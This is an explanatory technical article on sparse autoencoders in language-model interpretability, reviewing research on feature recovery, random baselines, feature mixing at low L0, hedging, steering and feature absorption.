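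Even an SAE with exactly the right directions can produce the wrong code. One of their examples has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the same three directions computes the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly. But the second feature, which was the strongest, is now the weaker of the two active latents, and the third feature's latent is zero.

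For an SAE with the true directions, Cui and colleagues derive the relation between the two kinds of error. If **e** is the difference between the true feature values and the code, then

$$\|x_p - \hat{x}_p\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + e^\top (W_p^\top W_p - I)\,e,$$

where $x_p$ is the activation and $\hat{x}_p$ its reconstruction. The matrix in brackets contains the overlaps between feature directions. In the example, **e** is (0, 0.8, 0.8). The error in the code is 1.28, the overlap term is −1.28, and the reconstruction error is zero. The SAE is not really at fault here, since the feature values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation and no encoder could tell them apart.

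Cancellation of this kind requires at least two active features. Cui and colleagues prove that as *S* approaches 1, so that almost every input has at most one active feature, the SAE with the lowest error recovers all the features. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

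Language models probably don't meet this condition, because a token such as "Canada" seems to activate many features at once. An SAE may still find the right features, because the theorem covers only the limit, and real SAEs have biases or thresholds that can filter out weak interference. But real SAEs may also have fewer latents than the model has features, a case the theorem excludes.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. Bounded reconstruction error is only one of them. Among other things, small groups of latents must have directions nearly at right angles to each other, and the latents must fire in enough different combinations to isolate each concept.

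If two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both always have the value 1 when active. The correct code uses two latents to reconstruct (1, 1). A single latent along the diagonal, with a value of 1.41, reconstructs it equally well with half the L0, so pressure for sparsity favours it over the correct code.

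### Searching for features that researchers planted

Theory of this kind doesn't predict how often trained SAEs fail, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on synthetic activations. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data. The features fired independently, which removed the problem of features that occur together. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

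In the first setting, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to find the features, and the other three designs missed them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average across inputs.

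In the second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. A feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs contributes so little to the average error that learning it barely lowers the training loss. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B also explained about 71% of the variance at an L0 of 40, so that figure is not unusually low.

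Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. On average 34 features are active at once, so the true L0 is 34. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent is active at a time. Features throughout the benchmark also have weaker correlations with each other. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features.

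Because the features are known, the benchmark can score latents directly, in three ways:

- *Mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. A latent halfway between two features at right angles scores 0.71 with either of them.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. It falls when several latents track the same feature.
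- *F1* treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches).

A narrow dictionary can still get full marks, since MCC and F1 don't penalise the 12,288 features that have no latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 from 15 to 45, five times at each setting, and no design scored an F1 above about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The features could therefore be read almost perfectly from the activations, but the SAEs lost part of that information.

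Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, explaining the most variance, but had poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were between them on both counts. This pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features, or the depth of the trees. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka while slightly lowering F1.

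### Why matching pursuit reconstructs so well

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents' responses from the original activation at once. A matching pursuit SAE, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced for concepts arranged in levels, selects latents one after another. It has no encoder weights of its own. At each step, it finds the direction $d_i$ that best fits the residual *r*, the part of the activation still missing from the reconstruction, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

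$$l_t = \arg\max_i\, d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\,d_{l_t}, \qquad r_0 = x.$$

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the new residual is perpendicular to the direction just used. Each step therefore lowers the squared error by $(d_{l_t} \cdot r_t)^2$.

Matching pursuit can reduce the error without finding the right features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions of feature A, (1, 0), and feature B, (0.6, 0.8), but has no latent for feature C, (0, 1). An input has A at 3 and C at 1, so the activation is (3, 1). Matching pursuit first selects latent A with a value of 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 1) and a squared error of 1. It then selects latent B with a value of 0.8, because B overlaps with C. The squared error falls to 0.36, but latent B has fired on an input that doesn't contain feature B.

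An encoder that computes all its latents at once can't easily make this mistake. Latent B's response to the original activation is 2.6, of which 1.8 comes from its overlap with A. If B fired at 2.6 alongside A, the error would rise from 1 to 3.6. Training therefore favours a threshold that keeps B inactive on such inputs.

To test whether matching pursuit benefits from overlap between features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching pursuit explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit overfits the overlap. The experiment supports this conclusion well because it varies the overlap and measures recovery separately from reconstruction.

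Matryoshka SAEs give up some reconstruction accuracy instead, because their early latents (here the first 128, 512 and 2,048) must also reconstruct each activation without the later ones. This limits how well the full dictionary can fit the activations.

Matryoshka's lead in recovering features is less certain than matching pursuit's failure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their own synthetic experiment, and Matryoshka came last of four designs. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance, which ranged from 77% to 90%. The two teams used different training settings and different recovery scores, so their results don't show which design is best. They do suggest that better reconstruction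 only sometimes accompanies better recovery.

### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic data provides several cases where an autoencoder reconstructs well but learns the wrong features, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right ones. It also lets researchers change one property at a time, as in the overlap experiment. But they can't use it to estimate how many latents in a language model's SAE are wrong, because that depends on properties of real features that nobody has measured.

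Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, or how strongly these overlap and correlate. Some concepts may not be single directions. They still call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because it satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction, and a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data isn't harder in some other way, such as having more overlap between features. In SynthSAEBench, the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. It is roughly 0.36 for random directions in only 100 dimensions, like those Korznikov and colleagues used. The near-total failures in their experiment may therefore overstate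 the problem in language models.

Some synthetic results match tests on language models. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench, while Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but score well. But TopK's advantage in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues did not carry over to language models, and they regard it as an artefact of the simplified data.

To study real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines in which part of the SAE stays random:

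- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate the latents are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probe accuracy is how often the single best latent correctly identifies a labelled concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others, such as its language, unchanged.

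| SAE | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Latents from the soft-frozen SAE were also almost as easy to describe as those from the fully trained SAE. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, used written descriptions of the latents to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% of the time for the fully trained one.

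Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each. Using completely random directions reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.57, so learning the directions matters for reconstruction.

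The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to the trained SAE, is also much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any latent's direction can reach a given feature. But a latent can pick up much of a feature without reaching it. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it rotate by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

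When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can also still learn, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Descriptions and probes test only when latents fire, so an autoencoder can score well on them even if its decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for those two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that predicted their firing with over 70% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

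## What happens to the latents when too few may be active?

If an input contains more features than the number of latents the SAE may activate, the reconstruction must leave some of them out. Training can reduce the resulting error by adding a little of the missing features to the directions of the latents that do fire, but each of those latents then contains parts of several features. In synthetic data, this effect is so strong that an SAE with exactly the right dictionary reconstructs worse than one with mixed latents.

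### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose two features have directions f₁ and f₂, which are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has the value 1 when active. Feature 1 fires alone on 30% of inputs, both features fire on 10%, and neither fires on the remaining 60%. The SAE has no bias and may use at most one latent per input.

Suppose the first latent fires whenever feature 1 does, and writes f₁ + a·f₂. If *a* is zero, the latent is pure. It reconstructs feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 2 on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. If *a* is above zero, the latent writes an unwanted amount *a* of feature 2 on 30% of inputs, but on the other 10% it falls short by only 1 − a:

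$$E(a) = 0.3a^2 + 0.1(1-a)^2.$$

The derivative, 0.6a − 0.2(1 − a), is zero at a = 0.25. The error there is 0.075, a quarter less than the pure latent's. Feature 2 is active on a quarter of the inputs that contain feature 1, so the latent with the lowest error adds the average amount of feature 2 to the reconstruction of all of them.

A real encoder can also vary the latent's value, but this doesn't remove the incentive. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used the same probabilities to plot the loss of an SAE with one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction. The loss was again lowest for a direction between f₁ and f₂. (The best direction contains about 0.3 of f₂ for each unit of f₁, and its error is 0.070.) Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

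If the autoencoder had a second latent but could still activate only one at a time, the error could fall to zero. The second latent would take the direction f₁ + f₂ and fire when both features are active, so no latent would represent feature 2 alone.

### Toy models trained below the true L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether trained SAEs mix features in this way. Their smallest toy model has five features at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, called the shared feature here, has a firing correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. Those four are uncorrelated with one another.

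A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. They started this SAE at the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the training loss. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive amount of the shared feature, but none of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they picked up a negative amount of the shared feature.

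Negative mixing could be common in language models, because many concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The amount of mixing depended on the correlation and on how far L0 was below its true value. At an L0 of 1.8, stronger correlations produced more mixing, and uncorrelated features did not mix. With the correlation fixed at 0.4 or −0.4, mixing increased as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features. The same pattern appeared at an L0 of 1.9 when the features overlapped slightly, as they probably do in language models.

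A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. (An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but left many latents correct.)

Raising L0 later in training did not fully correct the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to 11 over 25,000 training steps, and trained for another 5,000 steps at 11. Many of its latents were still wrong at the end. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 learned the correct features. The researchers suggest that the mixed latents form a local minimum, which training cannot easily leave.

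In this toy model, JumpReLU SAEs were less likely to end up too sparse. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Why a frontier plot would reject the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a ground-truth SAE for the 50-feature model, in which each latent is exactly one true feature. They limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared it with the SAE trained at that L0. On 100,000 samples, the ground-truth SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73, 44% lower.

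The comparison slightly favours the trained SAE, because the ground-truth SAE has no decoder bias and so can't add the average of the features it leaves out. By a rough calculation from the features' frequencies, the best possible bias would have lowered the ground-truth SAE's error by less than 1. More than half of the 2.15 gap must therefore have another cause, most likely the mixed latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted reconstruction error against L0 and found that the trained SAEs had lower error than the ground-truth SAE wherever L0 was below 11. This was true even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents hardly resembled any feature. A researcher who chose between the SAEs by comparing these curves would therefore reject the one with the correct dictionary.

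Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the incentive to mix is not peculiar to this toy model. Suppose latent *i* fires on an input that also contains feature *j*, but the limit keeps latent *j* from firing. Let the two features have values $m_i$ and $m_j$. Now tilt latent *i* slightly, from $f_i$ towards $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, and keep its length at one. The error from these two features becomes

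$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

which has a slope of $-2m_i m_j$ at ε = 0. The tilt also does harm on inputs where feature *j* is absent or has its own latent active, but that harm grows only with ε². A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total error. In the two-feature example, a = 0.01 saves 0.00199 on the inputs with both features and costs 0.00003 on those with feature 1 alone.

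The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error. Gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there, as it did in the five-feature experiment.

The theorem covers a simplified SAE with TopK, no biases, features at right angles, and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. It requires only that some inputs contain more than *k* active features, which is slightly different from requiring an L0 below the true one. If inputs contain 11 active features on average, many contain more, so a TopK SAE with *k* = 11 also meets the condition. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because inputs with many features can use more latents.

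The theorem doesn't explain the negative mixing in the toy models either. In the proof, $m_i m_j$ is always positive, so the error always decreases in the direction of positive mixing, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the argument extends to anti-correlated features. The theorem also predicts mixing wherever features occur together, but the five-feature SAEs mixed only correlated features. The proof leaves out the decoder bias, which probably explains both differences.

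These results weaken the frontier as a measure of quality, because lower error at the same L0 could come from mixing, and the plot can't show whether it does. They don't show that the newer designs reconstruct better because they mix more. At a fixed L0 below the true value, a mixed dictionary has lower error than an unmixed one, so reducing error conflicts with keeping latents monosemantic. But raising L0 towards its true value reduces both error and mixing.

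### Mixing in a narrow dictionary

An SAE can also lack a latent for a feature because its dictionary is too narrow. Chanin and colleagues call the resulting mixture hedging. They trained SAEs with a single latent on two features at right angles, and varied how often feature 2 fired with and without feature 1:

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is active | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is inactive | Amount of feature 2 in feature 1's latent |
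|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 20% | 0% | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative |

The decoder bias explains this pattern. It is part of every reconstruction, so it can supply the average amount of feature 2 present when feature 1 is inactive. The latent then adds the difference between the two percentages. When the features were independent, that difference was zero, and the bias contained feature 2 with a magnitude of 0.2. When feature 2 required feature 1, the difference was 0.2, and the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

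A high L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated and feature 2 could fire alone. In that case, mixing made the latent also fire on inputs with feature 2 alone, and the penalty discouraged this extra firing. In the other two cases, mixing did not make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent prevented hedging for both kinds of correlation, even with a low penalty.

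Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging, which also occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. In both cases, a missing feature ends up in the directions of other latents. The remedy for a narrow dictionary is to add latents, but that does not let more of them fire at once. Mixing at low L0 instead calls for a higher L0, which lets more of the existing latents fire.

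Whether an L0 is too low also depends on the width of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, not 11. A dictionary of this size should learn the 25 most frequent features, and on average 7.6 of those are active at once. Some mixing remained even at 7.6, because the other 25 features had no latents.

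To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measure for 64 random directions.

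On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased as width increased, but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such stylesheets. Hedging should occur between related latents like these.

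Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 affected hedging much less than varying width did, although hedging increased in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0. This is only weak evidence that low L0 does little harm in language models. The test detects mixing that disappears when latents are added to the dictionary, but adding latents doesn't allow more of them to fire at once. Mixing caused by a low L0 could therefore remain after latents are added, and the test would miss it.

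Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to hedging, because their first nested part acts as a narrow SAE.

### Could mixing explain weak steering?

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations as it generates text. If a latent stands for baseball, adding its direction should make the model write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of getting a concept into the output of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model judged whether each response contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than both, and worse even than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

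Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that setting L0 too low helps explain such results. Steering with a mixed latent would activate many features at once, including combinations that never occur in the model's training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Negative components may be worse, because the reverse of a feature's direction does not necessarily represent anything. They did not test this conjecture by steering with SAEs at different L0.

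In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide evidence against it as the main explanation. They steered Gemma 2 9B using SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 of only 10 or 11, which is lower than the L0 of the SAEs in AxBench. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on existing descriptions. With tags from several of these sites, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but worse than prompting. Denser SAEs made little difference.

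The success of these very sparse SAEs suggests that poor steering came less from low L0 than from how latents were chosen and labelled. Even with the original descriptions, the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones. But they kept only the 50 best matches from each site, which may have been the least mixed latents, so the experiment shows less about mixing. Their method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

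Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with L0 from about 50 to 820. They ranked the SAEs by automated interpretability score and by steering performance, then compared the rankings using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.30 overall, 0.54 for the SAEs with an L0 near 50, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. More interpretable SAEs tended to steer somewhat better, mainly among the sparsest ones.

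This fits the conjecture only loosely, because the interpretability score doesn't test a latent's direction. Wang and colleagues also point to the choice of latents. They selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

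### Is there a true L0 in a language model?

Calling an L0 too low assumes that there is a true L0, which exists only if activations are sums of a definite set of features, each with its own direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to linear features and cite work that found that language models represent some concepts as circles. A circle takes up at least two dimensions, so it's unclear how many latents a correct code should use for it.

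Even if all features were linear, their number might not be well defined. Features that always occur together can be counted as one or several without changing any activation. The count also depends on the level of detail. A comma could activate one feature for commas, or one for punctuation and another for the kind of mark, and these choices give different values for the true L0.

Part of the mathematical argument for mixing holds despite this objection. Minimizing squared error encourages each active latent to compensate for whatever the others leave out, so the latents' directions will generally change with L0 whether or not true features exist. But calling the directions at one L0 wrong requires a set of correct directions to compare them with.

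Real activations may also be harder to decompose than those in the toy models. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), strong correlations in language-model activations lead to dictionaries whose directions overlap heavily, which violates standard conditions for recovering a sparse code. Some of this overlap could come from mixing, since latents that contain the same extra feature point in similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap by placing their 50 features in 40 dimensions. The latents' directions were still most distinct at roughly the true L0, but this is a mild test compared with a language model.

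Trained SAEs may also fail in ways that an analysis of the loss does not predict. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features. The lowest-loss solution for a simple two-feature case is known to merge the features, but none of the 200 SAEs did this, and none recovered the full dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. The experiment covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and its SAEs were too dense rather than too sparse. It doesn't contradict the low-L0 experiments, in which the trained SAEs did mix features, but it is a reason not to predict a trained dictionary from the minimum of its loss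 alone.

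## Does pressure for sparsity cause feature absorption, and does a denser code cure it?

Pressure for sparsity causes feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent already represents. A denser code reduces absorption but does not remove it. Widening the dictionary, which also lowers reconstruction error, makes absorption worse in most designs.

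### Why absorption makes the code sparser

Suppose a model has a feature "animal" with direction **a** and a feature "dog" with direction **d**, at right angles to each other, and each has the value 1 when active. "Animal" is active on 30% of inputs. "Dog" is active on 10%, always together with "animal". An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

| | Animal latent writes | Dog latent writes | Code for a cat | Code for a dog | L0 | Error |
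|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | **a** | **d** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absorption | **a** | **a** + **d** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |

In the second row, the dog latent's decoder also includes the animal direction, so the animal latent doesn't have to fire on dogs. The animal latent's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with **a** − **d**, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so you can't tell from the error which one an SAE has learned. The second has a lower L0, so it would rank higher on a frontier plot.

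Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved that an L1 penalty leads towards it by small steps. Let the animal latent's encoder use **a** − δ**d** and let the dog latent write **d** + δ**a**, with δ between 0 (separate latents) and 1 (full absorption). On a dog, the animal latent has the value 1 − δ and the dog latent supplies the missing δ, so the reconstruction stays exact. The sum of the latents' values, averaged over all inputs, is

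$$0.1(2-\delta) + 0.2 = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta.$$

The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, however small its weight λ. The proof allows the dog latent's direction to have a length greater than one. If the length is fixed at one, the penalty on each dog falls by about 0.59 instead of 1, but it still falls all the way to δ = 1.

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could fire only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

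Absorption is often partial. A merged latent reconstructs its two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't match them both when their values vary separately. When the general feature's value varied, its latent still fired as a correction on inputs with both features, but only at 0.22 where it should have been 1. It didn't fire at all if the feature's value dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

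TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still benefits them by freeing an active latent for another feature. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 on twelve features, two of them in a hierarchy, and found clear absorption. From the firing rates they give, separate latents would need an L0 of 2.14, slightly more than the SAE had, while the absorbed code needs only 1.90. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BatchTopK would still absorb features at an L0 of 2.14 or higher.

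### The latent that missed "short"

To look for absorption in language models, researchers need a concept they can check for on every input, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, then recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on these activations. They compared the probes with the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover every layer at several L0 values.

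For each letter, one or a few latents were clearly the most aligned with the probe, but no SAE matched the probes' accuracy. In an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, while zeroing any other latent had little effect. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had this effect. This is good evidence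 that the latent carried the spelling information the model used.

They turned this case into a test with four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents by adding latents to a small probe for as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would change the model's preference for the correct letter.
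4. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 on the model's raw output scores.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. This measure is conservative because it ignores words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has already moved the spelling information to a later position in the prompt.

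Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones, and varied greatly between letters. They also found absorption in L1 SAEs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

The effect of width fits the mechanism, because a latent for "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the dictionary is wide enough to include that latent. In the example above, an SAE with a single latent could not absorb anything, although it would mix "dog" into "animal".

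### Using an absorbed latent as a detector

An absorbed latent is risky to use as a detector because its errors are systematic. The animal latent in the example has perfect precision, since it fires only on animals, and it detects two-thirds of them. But it misses every dog, so it would detect no animals on a website about dog breeding. A researcher using a latent to look for biased or deceptive behaviour could similarly miss an entire type of case.

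Absorption is hard to notice because researchers typically inspect a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This can reveal false alarms but not the cases the latent misses. To find those, they need labelled examples or a probe. The more specific latent still writes the general feature's direction, so the information is preserved, but an analyst has to know which other latents to check.

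Interventions have the same weakness. Setting the animal latent to zero would leave the animal direction in the reconstruction of every dog. Chanin and colleagues replaced one letter's latent with another's to try to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B gave for a word. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. It worked better with the narrower SAEs, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150.

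### How splitting differs from absorption

Feature splitting also replaces a general latent with more specific ones, but it leaves no unexplained gaps. One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 has one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Together they cover the whole letter, and an analyst can easily recognise what each does. Chanin and colleagues therefore don't consider splitting a problem in itself. Depending on the task, two latents may be more useful than one.

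Bussmann and colleagues point out that when the latent for punctuation splits into narrower ones, the dictionary no longer contains the general concept, which the model may use. They describe absorption as incomplete splitting, where the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept.

The test for absorption separates absorption from feature splitting by treating all the split latents as main latents. For the letter L, adding the second latent raised the small probe's F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. An absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", accounts for too few words to raise F1 as much as the second latent did. In Gemma Scope, splitting was also more common in sparser SAEs.

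Sparsity can also favour a latent that combines features with no hierarchy between them, such as "red" and "triangle", where neither implies the other. When both features occur, a single "red triangle" latent is active instead of two separate ones. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition.

### Absorption across designs, widths and L0 values

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues revised the first-letter test so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. They no longer measure the effect on the model's answer. Instead, they measure how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute *M* and other latents contribute *A*, the absorption score for a word is

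$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If the main latents supply three units of the "starts with S" direction and other latents supply one, the score is 0.25. The score is zero if the main latents account for all of that direction in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues average the score over all words the probe classifies correctly, and plot one minus the average so that higher is better.

In their settings, any latent that writes even slightly along the probe's direction counts towards *A*, so the score includes accidental overlap and mixing as well as absorption. A denser code has more active latents that could overlap by accident, which should raise its score. But absorption scores still fell as L0 rose, which strengthens the evidence that denser codes absorb less.

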